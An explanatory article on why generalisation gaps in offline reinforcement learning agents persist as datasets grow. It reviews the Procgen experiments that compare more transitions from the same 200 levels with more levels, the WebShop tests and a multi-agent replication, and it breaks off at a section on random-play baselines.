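# Why generalisation gaps in learned agents can persist as data grows: dataset size against environment diversity

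## Agents, environments and the gap between training and test returns

A generalisation gap is the difference between how well a machine-learning system performs on the cases it learned from and how well it performs on new ones. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. It usually shows this gap when it moves from the game levels, kitchens or websites it learned in to unfamiliar ones. Many agents learn from recordings of earlier behaviour, because letting a half-trained agent practise can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Whoever makes those recordings has to decide whether to record more in the same settings or in new ones.

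Procgen is a suite of 16 simple two-dimensional games in which a program builds each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of levels is practically endless. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained agents on recordings of skilled play from 200 levels. Agents trained on a million steps played those levels fairly well and unfamiliar levels noticeably worse. Training on ten million steps from the same 200 levels left the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar levels almost unchanged.

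### The formal setting

Here, an environment is one setting in which an agent acts, such as a single game level, room or website. Many papers instead call the whole game the environment and the level a task, an instance or a context. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and acts. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A transition, written $(s, a, r, s')$, records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. A trajectory is the sequence of transitions from one attempt at a task, and is called a demonstration if someone recorded it for imitation. The return is the total reward collected in one attempt, though many formulas shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$.

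A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts it. The behaviour policy is the agent or person whose actions fill the dataset. In the Procgen recordings, it was another trained agent. Mediratta and colleagues also used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the task is to buy a product matching a written instruction. People supplied some of the WebShop trajectories.

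For a single environment, the standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$ and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. The tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ in essentially this form:

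$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Training changes only the factor $\pi$, while a new level changes $\rho$ and $T$, so even an unchanged policy will encounter different states there.

To talk about many environments at once, researchers use the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced with visitors to a website in mind. A visitor's age, location and device affect how the visitor responds to each page. They stay the same for the whole visit, and the site may not know them. Each combination of such facts is a context, and each context fixes a starting state, a transition rule and a reward. The possible states and actions are common to all contexts. In symbols, the model is a tuple $(C, S, A, \mathcal{M})$, where $C$ is the set of contexts and $\mathcal{M}$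 maps each context $c$ to its own decision process:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, T^c, R^c, \rho^c)$$

In Procgen the context is the level seed, which determines the starting layout and how the level responds to the agent's actions. The reward rule is the same across a game's levels. In WebShop the context is the instruction, which changes the starting page and what counts as a good purchase, but not how the shop works. In both, the agent acts on the screen or web page it sees and never observes $c$ itself.

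*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does not count chance events inside a level as new contexts. If a monster moves differently on the second attempt, the recording gains new transitions, but the number of environments stays at 200.

The experimenter then splits the contexts into a training set $C_{\text{train}}$, from which all the recordings come, and a disjoint test set $C_{\text{test}}$. Mediratta and colleagues used 200 training levels and 100 test levels for each Procgen game, plus 50 more for choosing settings such as learning rates. The same generator produced all of them, which makes this a fairly lenient test compared with moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot, where the new contexts come from a different source. Even so, nothing in the formalism guarantees that a policy will generalise, since, as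 Kirk and colleagues point out, one can construct sets of contexts in which experience of some is useless for the others. Success on the test levels depends on structure that they share with the training levels and that the agent has learned.

### Four families of learning method

In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts in the training environments, collects transitions, updates its policy and then collects more with the updated policy. If it learns to act badly in some situations, the next batch of data includes the results of those actions. The standard Procgen protocol allows 25 million environment steps on 200 levels.

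In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try any actions until training is over. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reasons for accepting this restriction, including that a robot cannot crash thousands of times and a hospital cannot try arbitrary treatments.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest offline method. It ignores rewards and trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation, much as an image classifier predicts a label. Its weakness is that errors compound. One wrong action can lead to a state that the behaviour policy never visited, where the clone has had no training and is likely to err again. Levine and colleagues explain that if the clone errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ on states like those in the data and an attempt lasts $H$ steps, the best available worst-case bound on the number of mistakes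 grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. The bound would grow only as $H\varepsilon$ if an expert could also label the states that the clone itself reaches. With one error per thousand steps and attempts of 100 steps, those terms come to 10 mistakes and 0.1. Errors can compound even in the levels the recordings came from, so a policy may match its data closely and still play its training levels badly.

Offline reinforcement learning does use the rewards, and it aims to beat the behaviour policy. Typically it learns a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A common version moves each estimate towards the target

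$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The problem comes from the maximum, which covers every action available in the next state, including actions that nobody took there, for which the network's estimate is a guess. Some guesses are too high, and the maximum tends to select those. An online agent would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent collects no new data to correct it with. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how much this matters by training two agents at once with the same algorithm on the same growing store of transitions. Only one agent chose the actions that produced those transitions, and the other did much worse in every trial.

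Offline methods therefore steer away from actions missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' method considers only actions that resemble recorded ones. Others deliberately underestimate values so that the agent rarely prefers an untested action. This pessimism guards against unfamiliar actions in familiar environments, but that doesn't establish how it affects performance in unfamiliar ones. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) proved for an idealised case that even extreme pessimism need not hurt performance in unseen contexts, provided it respects the symmetries of the problem. A problem has such a symmetry if, for example, a robot arm should behave the same way however the scene is rotated. Mild pessimism can do worse if it breaks the symmetry, for example because the recordings are uneven.

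Return-conditioned sequence models don't use value estimates. The best known is the Decision Transformer of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), which uses the architecture behind language models to predict the next action from recent states, recent actions and the return still to come in that trajectory. This return comes from the recorded data during training, but at test time the user sets it to a high target and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained such a model only on random walks through a graph, and it produced shortest paths when they conditioned it on the highest returns.

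### Measuring the gap

Write $J_{\text{train}}$ for a policy's average return over the training contexts and $J_{\text{test}}$ for its average over the test contexts. The generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}$$

Both terms are measured by running the trained policy. $J_{\text{train}}$ is neither the average return of the recorded trajectories nor a measure of how well the policy predicts recorded actions. Researchers usually rescale returns before averaging across games with different scoring, often so that 0 and 1 stand for a low and a high reference score in each game.

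An agent can improve on levels it has never seen while the gap between its training and test returns stays constant or widens. Suppose it scores 0.60 in training levels and 0.40 in test levels. If more data raises these scores to 0.65 and 0.45, the gap is still 0.20. If they rise to 0.80 and 0.50, the gap widens to 0.30, although test return has risen by a quarter. The gap can also shrink without any improvement on new levels. If training return falls to 0.50 and test return stays at 0.40, the gap halves, but the agent is no better at unseen levels than before.

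Kirk and colleagues make the same point with a policy that acts at random, which performs about equally badly everywhere and so has a gap close to zero. They recommend test return as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. The gap is useful because someone about to deploy an agent may prefer one whose training return reliably predicts its later performance, even if its average score is somewhat lower. Rearranging the definition gives $J_{\text{test}} = J_{\text{train}} - \text{gap}$, so test return improves if training return rises while the gap stays the same, or if the gap shrinks while training return stays the same. Even if more data does not close the gap, it may therefore still improve test return by raising training return.

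### Three things that "more data" can mean

A dataset can grow in ways that are largely independent of each other. The table starts with the million steps from the opening example and changes one factor at a time. Its figures are illustrative.

| Change | Levels | Transitions | Transitions per level | Who plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting dataset | 200 | 1 million | 5,000 | one skilled policy |
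| More transitions | 200 | 10 million | 50,000 | the same policy |
| More environments | 2,000 | 1 million | 500 | the same policy |
| Wider state coverage | 200 | 1 million | 5,000 | the skilled policy plus exploratory play |

State coverage is the share of possible situations and actions in the training environments that appear in the data. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures it by counting the distinct state-action pairs in a dataset and dividing by the count in a reference dataset of equal size from the same decision process. Because the two datasets are the same size, the ratio reflects variety rather than quantity. In the paper's example of a five-by-five grid, a policy that moves at random spreads its visits more evenly than an expert, even one that acts randomly half the time.

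Coverage depends on the policy that collects the data. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state records only one action per state, however long it runs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes this problem for hand-written heuristics. A random policy tries every action, but only in the states it can reach, which in a hard level may be limited to the first few metres. Coverage also depends on the environment. A policy that never opens doors will explore a whole building if the doors are already open, but only one room if they are shut.

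More transitions do not always widen coverage. A deterministic policy in a deterministic level produces the same trajectory every time, so collecting ten times the data yields ten copies of one trajectory. If either has some randomness, extra attempts add new states, though a skilled policy that keeps to its usual route will add fewer and fewer. Better coverage can matter a great deal for offline learning. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of industrial scheduling, found that coverage mattered more than the quality of the recorded solutions, and attributed this partly to features peculiar to scheduling, such as recorded trajectories of equal length.

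But coverage within the training environments has a limit. A dataset could contain every action in every reachable state of 200 levels and still contain nothing from level 201. Only the third row of the table adds levels. For a question about new levels, the natural unit to count is the level, and the statistical argument for environment diversity (how many distinct environments the data come from and how much they differ) starts from this point. Adding levels also has a drawback when the total number of steps is fixed. With a million steps, ten times as many levels means a tenth of the steps in each, perhaps too few to show how to win any of them.

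In practice, the number of transitions and the number of environments tend to grow together, and the skill of the behaviour policy often changes with them. A laboratory that doubles its demonstrations by recording in twice as many kitchens increases both, so it can't tell from the improvement alone which increase caused it. Separating their effects requires an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed. Mediratta and colleagues did this for single agents. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) have since varied transitions and training tasks separately for teams of agents.

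## Ten times the transitions from the same 200 game levels

Mediratta and colleagues, four researchers at Meta and University College London, posted the Procgen study online in December 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. Until then, most offline datasets came from a single environment, such as one Atari game or one simulated walking body. Researchers tested agents in the same environment the data came from, so the tests didn't measure how well agents performed on new levels.

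### The games, the recordings and the score

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, several of which resemble arcade classics. In CoinRun, the player runs past saws and enemies to a coin at the far right. In Heist, the player searches a maze for coloured keys that open the way to a gem. StarPilot is a scrolling shooter. The level generator sets the layout, the artwork, and the position and timing of objects. In every game, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and selects one of 15 actions.

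A level's seed determines all the randomness in the level. Even in Chaser, a maze game modelled on Ms. Pac-Man, the enemies' seemingly random moves depend on the seed. A second recording of the same level therefore adds something new only where the player acts differently.

Mediratta and colleagues first trained an agent for each game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual online reinforcement learning algorithm for Procgen, for 25 million steps on levels 0 to 199 at easy difficulty. They then ran the trained agent on the same levels and recorded its transitions, one million per game for most experiments and ten million for the largest. They used levels 200 to 249 to choose settings and levels from 250 upwards for testing. Other researchers can load the Procgen recordings for each game with PyTorch's *GenDGRLExperienceReplay*.

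Mediratta and colleagues call this the expert dataset, although the player was much better at some games than at others. The player averaged 9.6 points out of 10 in CoinRun, but only 2.7 in Leaper, a road-crossing game like Frogger. They also built a mixed dataset, half from the expert and half from an earlier version of the same player that scored half as well. The mixed dataset's average return was about three quarters of the expert's.

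They trained six offline methods on these data:

- behavioural cloning, using an image-recognition network;
- a cloning transformer, which predicts the next action from the earlier states and actions of the attempt;
- the Decision Transformer, which also takes a target return;
- batch-constrained Q-learning, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues;
- conservative Q-learning, which pushes down the estimated value of unrecorded actions;
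- implicit Q-learning, which estimates how good the best recorded actions are and never evaluates the others.

Every model had roughly one million parameters, which is very small by current standards. A university group with a single graphics processor could therefore run the benchmark, but the results describe small networks trained from scratch.

The study rescales each game's return $R$ with constants from Cobbe and colleagues:

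$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the best attainable return, or an estimate of it. $R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained with the screen blanked out. In CoinRun, $R_{\max}$ is 10 and $R_{\min}$ is 5, so an average return of 7.5 becomes a score of 0.5. A score of zero means that the agent does no better than the blind policy. Random play usually scores below zero, and Keshari (2026) put it at −0.34 for CoinRun in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*

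### Where the agents stood after one million transitions

The study's charts show interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results. The table below gives plain averages over the 16 games, using the appendix's returns for each game converted to the normalised scale, so its values differ somewhat from the charts. The gaps use unrounded averages.

| Method, trained on 1 million expert transitions | Training return | Test return | Gap |
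|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Cloning transformer | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The recorded expert averaged 0.55 on this scale. With the smallest expert dataset, behavioural cloning already reached more than nine tenths of that score on familiar levels. A clone seldom plays much better than the player it copies, so more recordings of that player could raise its score on those levels only a little. On unseen levels, the clone scored less than half as much as on familiar ones.

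Results for individual games differ greatly from the average. In Heist, the clone scored 7.8 on training levels and 2.4 on unseen ones. The game awards ten points for the gem and nothing otherwise, so the clone solved 78% of training levels and 24% of unseen ones. Keshari found that random play solves about 32% of unseen Heist levels. The evaluations were separate, so the comparison is rough, but the clone evidently transferred little or none of its skill from the training levels to unseen ones.

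The methods' scores differ most in Miner, a digging game with falling boulders. The clone scored 12.4 points on the training levels and 7.9 on new levels, while the Decision Transformer fell from 11.4 to 1.5. In Leaper, the clone scored 2.8 on both sets of levels because the expert it copied had hardly learned the game.

### Five and ten million transitions

In the size experiment, Mediratta and colleagues enlarged the expert dataset from one million transitions to five million and then ten million. The same player generated all the data on the same 200 levels. They kept the model size and other settings the same, except that the larger runs made a fixed three passes over the data, while the smaller ones ended when the score on the validation levels stopped improving.

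Training and test returns both rose slightly for all six methods, including behavioural cloning, batch-constrained Q-learning and the Decision Transformer, and the gap between the two returns stayed almost constant. The study presents these results only as curves and describes none of the gains on new levels as significant.

Ten times as much play on the same levels raised the clone's training and test returns by about the same amount. If the clone had failed on new levels because it had seen too little of each old one, the extra data should have narrowed the gap between them. Suppose the gap stays at 0.27 and the training return eventually reaches the expert's 0.55. The test return would then stop at about 0.28, compared with 0.24 after the first million transitions, however much more of the expert's play anyone recorded on those levels.

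The three offline reinforcement learning methods had more room to improve on the training levels, where they scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Extra data did little for them there either, so something other than the amount of data was limiting them. Mediratta and colleagues remark that algorithms tend to underfit on Procgen, meaning that they have trouble learning even the training levels. These methods have low test returns because the agents play the training levels badly and unfamiliar levels even worse.

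Mediratta and colleagues also ran the size experiment with weaker play. They again used 200 levels and datasets of one, five and ten million transitions, but sampled them from the PPO player's complete training history, which covers 25 million transitions from its first random moves to its final skill. This history should contain many more mistakes and detours than the expert's play, and so a wider range of situations within each level.

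All six methods did badly on this data. Normalised returns were near or below zero on both the training and test levels. The Decision Transformer stayed within about 0.02 of zero, and behavioural cloning scored roughly between −0.14 and −0.06. As the data grew, training return tended to rise slowly, while test return hardly changed. The experiment is weak evidence about the generalisation gap, because no method learned to play even the training levels, which left little performance to lose on new ones. It does show that, with these methods, a varied record of a player's training does not replace good demonstrations.

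The mixed dataset, with its two fixed levels of skill, gave better results. After one million transitions, behavioural cloning's scores, averaged as in the table, were 0.38 on training levels and 0.19 on test levels. The gap of 0.19 was well below the 0.27 with expert data, but only because training return had fallen further than test return.

### One million transitions from up to 100,000 levels

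In the diversity experiment, Mediratta and colleagues kept the total at one million transitions but drew them from 200, 400, 800, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 levels. For each number of levels, they trained a new PPO player on those levels for 25 million steps and recorded its play, so the demonstrator changed along with the levels. They then trained the six offline methods with the same settings throughout and tested them on 100 levels outside the training range.

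Test return rose with the number of levels for every method, while training return changed little. The gap therefore narrowed because the agents played better on new levels.

With 1,000 levels, the average level supplies 1,000 transitions, compared with 5,000 with 200 levels. With 100,000 levels it supplies ten, which is too few for a complete attempt in most of the games, so the largest collection probably did not contain every level on which its player had trained. The agents still did better on new levels, which suggests that much of the detail in the 200-level recordings was of no use outside those levels.

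A similar pattern was already known from online learning. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, at the hard setting and for 200 million steps, and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Unlike the offline agents, theirs also became better at their training levels in many games once the set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others. Offline agents have less to gain from such a curriculum because they already learn from recordings of a competent player getting through the levels.

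When the total number of transitions is fixed, adding levels leaves less data per level, which may have affected the result. Mediratta and colleagues tested this in a follow-up by recording ten attempts on every level, with 200, 400, 800 or 1,000 levels, so the total grew with the number of levels. For behavioural cloning, batch-constrained Q-learning and both transformers, the gap shrank slightly as levels were added, much as it had when the total stayed at one million. The researchers concluded that the amount of data per level does not affect generalisation.

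That conclusion is broader than the follow-up can support, because it covers only a fivefold range of levels. Mediratta and colleagues stopped at 1,000 because larger datasets no longer fitted on one graphics processor. Together, the two experiments show that the trend between 200 and 1,000 levels is much the same whether the data per level shrink to a fifth or stay at ten attempts. The simplest explanation is that the number of levels produced the trend. To check that their choice of 50 validation levels was not responsible, Mediratta and colleagues also increased that number in proportion to the training set, and the outcome was the same.

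### Why cloning did better than offline reinforcement learning

Among the offline methods, behavioural cloning had the highest average return on both training and test levels, whether the data was expert or mixed. On expert data, it had the best mean test return in 12 of the 16 games, sometimes by a very small margin. Offline reinforcement learning led in BigFish, BossFight, FruitBot and StarPilot. In StarPilot, for instance, implicit Q-learning scored 22.9 on unseen levels and behavioural cloning scored 17.7. The PPO agent, trained online, outscored every offline method on average on both sets of levels.

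The success of cloning on mixed data was unexpected, because earlier work had usually found offline reinforcement learning better than cloning when the recorded play was poor. To rule out a faulty implementation, Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested the same methods on a single level of each game, then repeated this with a second level. On expert data, most methods played about as well as PPO in most games. On mixed data from one of the two levels, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in 9 of the 16 games. This agrees with the earlier work, so the code appears to have worked, and the difficulty must come from learning on many levels and playing on others.

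Mediratta and colleagues attribute it to the caution of agents trained to avoid unrecorded actions. They suppose that such an agent falls back on poor actions on a new level, where almost every state is unfamiliar. A clone, which has no such restriction, acts as the demonstrator did in the training state that the network represents as most similar. This works well if the network has learned to compare states by the right features. They attribute PPO's advantage to the wider range of states it encounters while collecting its own data.

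The study did not test the explanation about caution, and later work complicates it. Weltevrede and colleagues proved that extreme pessimism need not harm generalisation in an idealised case. They also trained networks on deliberately pessimistic value estimates for a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder was at one of four points around the circle in training, but could be at any point on it in testing. Performance from new positions stayed close to the optimum even with pessimism ten times the maximum return, provided the estimates were the same for rotated versions of a situation. If the estimates differed between rotated versions, more pessimism made performance worse.

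Part of the original explanation could still be right. Recordings cover some situations much better than others, and offline methods make pessimistic estimates where coverage is thin. In the Procgen data, some levels supplied several times as many transitions as the average level. The estimates could well be uneven for reasons unrelated to how the game works, and agents would then carry that unevenness to new levels. If so, the harm comes from which situations get pessimistic estimates, and making the method less pessimistic everywhere might not help.

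Neither version explains why the gap persisted with ten times as much data. Behavioural cloning involves no pessimism, yet its gap of 0.27 was slightly larger than that of any of the three pessimistic methods. Pessimism may account for some of the difference between methods on new levels, but an explanation for the persistent gap must also apply to behavioural cloning.

### New instructions in an online shop

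Mediratta and colleagues tested whether the findings hold when the goal changes by using WebShop, the simulated shop with more than a million real products. A typical instruction is to buy an easy-to-use blue electric foot grinder for less than 50 dollars. The agents had to choose among search results, select options and buy, while a ready-made language model wrote the search queries.

WebShop came with 1,571 human trajectories but without step-by-step rewards, and Mediratta and colleagues recovered the rewards for only 452 of them by replaying the recorded clicks in the simulator. They trained on 398 trajectories, about 3,700 transitions, validated on the remaining 54, and evaluated the agents on 500 other instructions. They tested only behavioural cloning, batch-constrained Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, because the web pages were too long for the transformers and implicit Q-learning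 could not easily handle a list of possible actions that changes from page to page.

Cloning again had the best average score, which includes partial credit for partly correct purchases, on both training and test instructions. It also made the most fully correct purchases on the test instructions, although batch-constrained Q-learning was slightly ahead on the training ones. Cloning's training and test scores were not far apart, but this depended on when training stopped. With longer training on the same data, all three methods improved a great deal on the training instructions and began to do worse on the test instructions, so a gap opened between the two.

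For larger datasets, Mediratta and colleagues generated between 100 and 10,000 episodes with a policy that WebShop's creators had trained on human demonstrations. This policy scored about 60 out of 100 on test instructions and bought exactly the right product 29% of the time. Training and test scores rose markedly once the dataset reached 500 episodes. After that, the scores of all three methods were nearly flat, though the two offline reinforcement learning methods continued to make slightly more fully correct purchases.

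The WebShop experiment differs from the one in Procgen because a new WebShop episode generally brings a new instruction, and so a new environment. Mediratta and colleagues note that the larger datasets are also the more diverse ones. Going from 500 episodes to 10,000 multiplied the transitions and also added many instructions, so the flat scores don't isolate the effect of more data from a fixed set of environments. If anything, they cast some doubt on the view that new environments always help, since new instructions had also stopped making much difference.

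There are at least two plausible reasons for that. The artificial shopper earned an average reward of 5.8 to 5.9 out of 10 in every dataset, and an agent that imitates a mediocre shopper will tend towards mediocre results however many examples it sees. The instructions may also differ less from each other than game levels do. They all refer to the same shop, with the same kinds of page and buttons, so a few hundred could be enough to learn to match a description to a product. Mediratta and colleagues did not try the harder test of training on some product categories and shopping in others.

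A test of fixed diversity in WebShop would need many more attempts at the same 398 instructions. Mediratta and colleagues ran that kind of experiment only in Procgen.

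## Repeat studies and weaknesses in the evidence

In September 2026, Hidaoui and colleagues, a group led from InstaDeep, published experiments on teams of agents that have to cooperate. Their main findings about transitions and environments agree with those from Procgen, but the two studies differ too much for one to be a simple replication of the other.

### Teams of agents in four simulated worlds

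The experiments used four existing suites of tasks. In the robot warehouse suite, robots fetch requested goods, and an attempt ends when two robots collide. In Connector, each agent draws a path between two points on a grid, and its path blocks the other agents. In Level-Based Foraging, agents must gather around a food item until their combined strength is enough to collect it. SMAX is a simplified version of StarCraft combat between squads of marines.

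A task fixes features such as map size and the number of agents, for example a medium warehouse with eight robots. Each task counts as one environment here, though it can contain more variety than a Procgen level. In Connector, agents start each attempt in random positions, so a single task contains many puzzles.

The test tasks are mostly larger than the training tasks, which makes this a harder test than Procgen's. The training warehouses have two, four or eight robots, while every test warehouse has 16 or 32. In Connector, the largest training grid has 39 squares on a side and the smallest test grid has 42.

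Hidaoui and colleagues recorded an online agent at regular intervals during its training, so the data range from poor to skilled play. They divided the offline agent's score on each task by the online agent's best return on that task. A score of 1 therefore means that the offline agent matched that best return, even on a task it had never seen.

They varied the number of transitions only in the warehouses. The smallest dataset had 15,616 attempts per task and the largest had 78,080, or about 48 million and 246 million transitions over all eight training tasks. Training return rose with the extra data, while test return levelled off, so the gap widened. In Procgen the gap stayed roughly constant, perhaps because the clone had little room to improve on its training levels.

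The warehouse result covers a fivefold increase in dataset size in one suite, and the number of passes over the data probably changed too. The study's default schedule processes about 576 million transitions. If the experiment used that schedule, the agents went through the smallest dataset about twelve times and the largest just over twice. The plateau may also be partly due to the size of the test teams, since longer recordings of eight robots may contain little about how to manage the crowding that 32 robots cause.

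Recordings of better play had a similar effect to a larger number of recordings. Agents trained on recordings from the last third of the online agent's training earned higher returns in the training warehouses but only marginally higher returns in the test warehouses. Recordings from the first two thirds gave the worst results on both.

### Adding tasks, and the data that came with them

In the other experiment, Hidaoui and colleagues started with one training task and added more, up to the full set in each suite. The table shows the largest improvement in test return, averaged over three learning methods, and each method's test score with the full training set. Oryx is an offline reinforcement learning method designed for teams.

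| Suite | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain in test return | Oryx | Conservative Q-learning | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot warehouse | 8 | 12 | 5.4 times | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Connector | 10 | 11 | 2.9 times | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| SMAX | 5 | 7 | 3.2 times | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 5 | 4 | 1.3 times | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

In the warehouses, test return rose almost steadily while training return fell, which narrowed the gap between them. Gains tended to flatten after a certain number of tasks in every suite. Conservative Q-learning was an exception to the general improvement, as it got worse at Level-Based Foraging when tasks were added.

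Adding tasks also added data, because each training task has its own dataset. Going from one Connector task to ten increased the recordings from about 10 million transitions to about 102 million. The main Procgen diversity experiment avoided this problem by holding the total at one million transitions. The size experiment in the warehouses partly addresses it. Five times as much data from the same tasks did little to raise test return, so the extra transitions are unlikely to explain a 5.4-fold gain. The other three suites have no such check.

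The number of tasks may also matter less than which tasks they are. Adding an eight-robot warehouse brings the training set closer to a test with 16 robots than adding another two-robot warehouse does. Hidaoui and colleagues' theorem bounds performance by the distance from a test task to its nearest training task, so one well-chosen task could account for much of an improvement.

### Why the studies disagree about cloning

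Behavioural cloning had the best average in Procgen, but an offline reinforcement learning method came first in all four team suites. Hidaoui and colleagues describe this as sequence models outperforming cloning. But their cloning agent is also a sequence model, and all three methods use the same network architecture, so the comparison is between training objectives.

The advantage also varies by environment. It is clear in the warehouses and Connector, but in SMAX and Level-Based Foraging the best method leads cloning by about 0.01, less than the margin of error. Neither reinforcement learning method wins everywhere. Across all test tasks, Oryx scored 0.75, cloning 0.72 and conservative Q-learning 0.70.

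Hidaoui and colleagues suggest that the Procgen study favoured cloning by using only expert data, but this can't be the whole explanation, because cloning also did best on Procgen's mixed data. Hidaoui and colleagues' own changes to the learning methods may also have contributed to the difference in results. They drew every training batch evenly from all tasks, and when they instead filled each batch from one randomly chosen task, the two reinforcement learning methods lost 37% of their test return on average. Leaving out a procedure that masks absent agents and shuffles the order of the others lowered test return by about 16%. Mediratta and colleagues trained methods developed for single environments on 200 levels, so part of the weakness they found may come from how those methods handle many environments at once.

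Network size also affected returns. Hidaoui and colleagues trained warehouse models with between 116,000 and 13 million parameters on a fixed dataset, and both training and test returns rose consistently up to 6.2 million parameters. In the other, easier suites, returns stopped improving at smaller sizes. Earlier work with Oryx on a single task had found that the narrowest network performed best, so larger networks seem to become useful when the data come from several tasks.

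### Earlier results from online agents, and some student work

Cobbe and colleagues trained online agents on Procgen for 200 million steps regardless of the number of levels, and the agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. This training averages two million steps per level with 100 levels and 2,000 with 100,000 levels. With 100 levels, the agents still overfitted in almost every game.

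Some of the same researchers had already found this pattern in CoinRun, the earliest of the Procgen games. They built it partly because a previous benchmark, based on Sonic the Hedgehog, had too few training levels for agents to generalise from, which made progress hard to measure.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried an extreme case, in which every attempt started at the same level and followed a fixed sequence. An agent moved on only after completing a level, and it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games the agents became competent on the early levels and seemed to be making steady progress, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that carried over. The agents collected their own experience, so poor recorded data can't explain the failure.

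A few bachelor's projects at Delft University of Technology have studied similar questions in small gridworlds. *Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarazona Rodriguez, 2024), for example, compared implicit Q-learning with behavioural cloning. The projects' findings on dataset size differ. One found that more data helped only when it brought more variety, while another found appreciable gains from both larger and more diverse datasets. These are small student projects and can't settle the question, but they suggest that the effect of adding data may depend on what the new recordings contain.

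### Limits of the Procgen design

Mediratta and colleagues varied dataset size only tenfold, and only with 200 levels. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how more transitions would affect generalisation with 20 levels or 10,000. The effect could be quite different when there are few transitions per level. With ten per level, for instance, a larger dataset would include whole attempts that the smaller one had cut short or missed.

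Training also made only three passes over the larger datasets, compared with at least ten over the one-million-transition dataset. The settings of the two transformers may have changed too. The study's text describes them as constant, but its appendix lists separate settings for the ten-million-transition dataset, in which the cloning transformer looks back over 5 steps instead of 30. Cloning with an ordinary image network kept the same settings, so it gives a cleaner comparison between dataset sizes.

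A larger network than the small ones in the study might have benefited more from ten million transitions. The warehouse results support this possibility, as does Cobbe and colleagues' finding that wider networks improved online agents' performance on unseen Procgen levels. Neither offline study varied network size and dataset size together, so the question remains open.

The diversity experiment has a different weakness, because it used a separate demonstrator for each level count. Each demonstrator trained for 25 million steps. The one with 200 levels had 125,000 steps per level and could memorise moves that work only on those levels, while the one with 100,000 levels had 250 steps per level and had to rely on habits that work more widely. A clone of the second demonstrator might do better on new levels because it copied better habits, rather than because it saw more levels. Recording the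 second demonstrator on just 200 levels would separate these explanations, but the study didn't include that comparison.

Training results also vary by chance. Mediratta and colleagues trained three BigFish experts that differed only in their random seed, and the average returns in the resulting datasets were 12.0, 14.0 and 6.7. Averaging over 16 games reduces this variation, but what remains makes small differences in results between level counts hard to interpret.

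The largest level counts are partly nominal as well, and it is possible to estimate by how much. If a dataset holds $m$ attempts, each on a level drawn at random from $N$, the expected number of distinct levels is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^m\right)$$

Attempt lengths differ between games, so the table below uses two illustrative values.

| Levels available | Distinct levels if attempts last 100 steps | Distinct levels if attempts last 300 steps |
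|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 960 |
| 10,000 | 6,300 | 2,800 |
| 100,000 | 9,500 | 3,300 |

On these assumptions, increasing the number of available levels from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the number actually recorded by about one-sixth to one-half, rather than tenfold. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of levels beyond the first several thousand. The comparison between 200 and 1,000 levels is largely unaffected, as is the finding that test return improves over that range.

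### What a gap looks like beside random play

Keshari, an independent researcher, raised a more basic problem in September 2026. A gap between two returns is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent would score by acting at random. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games for eight million steps, then compared them with random play on the same levels.

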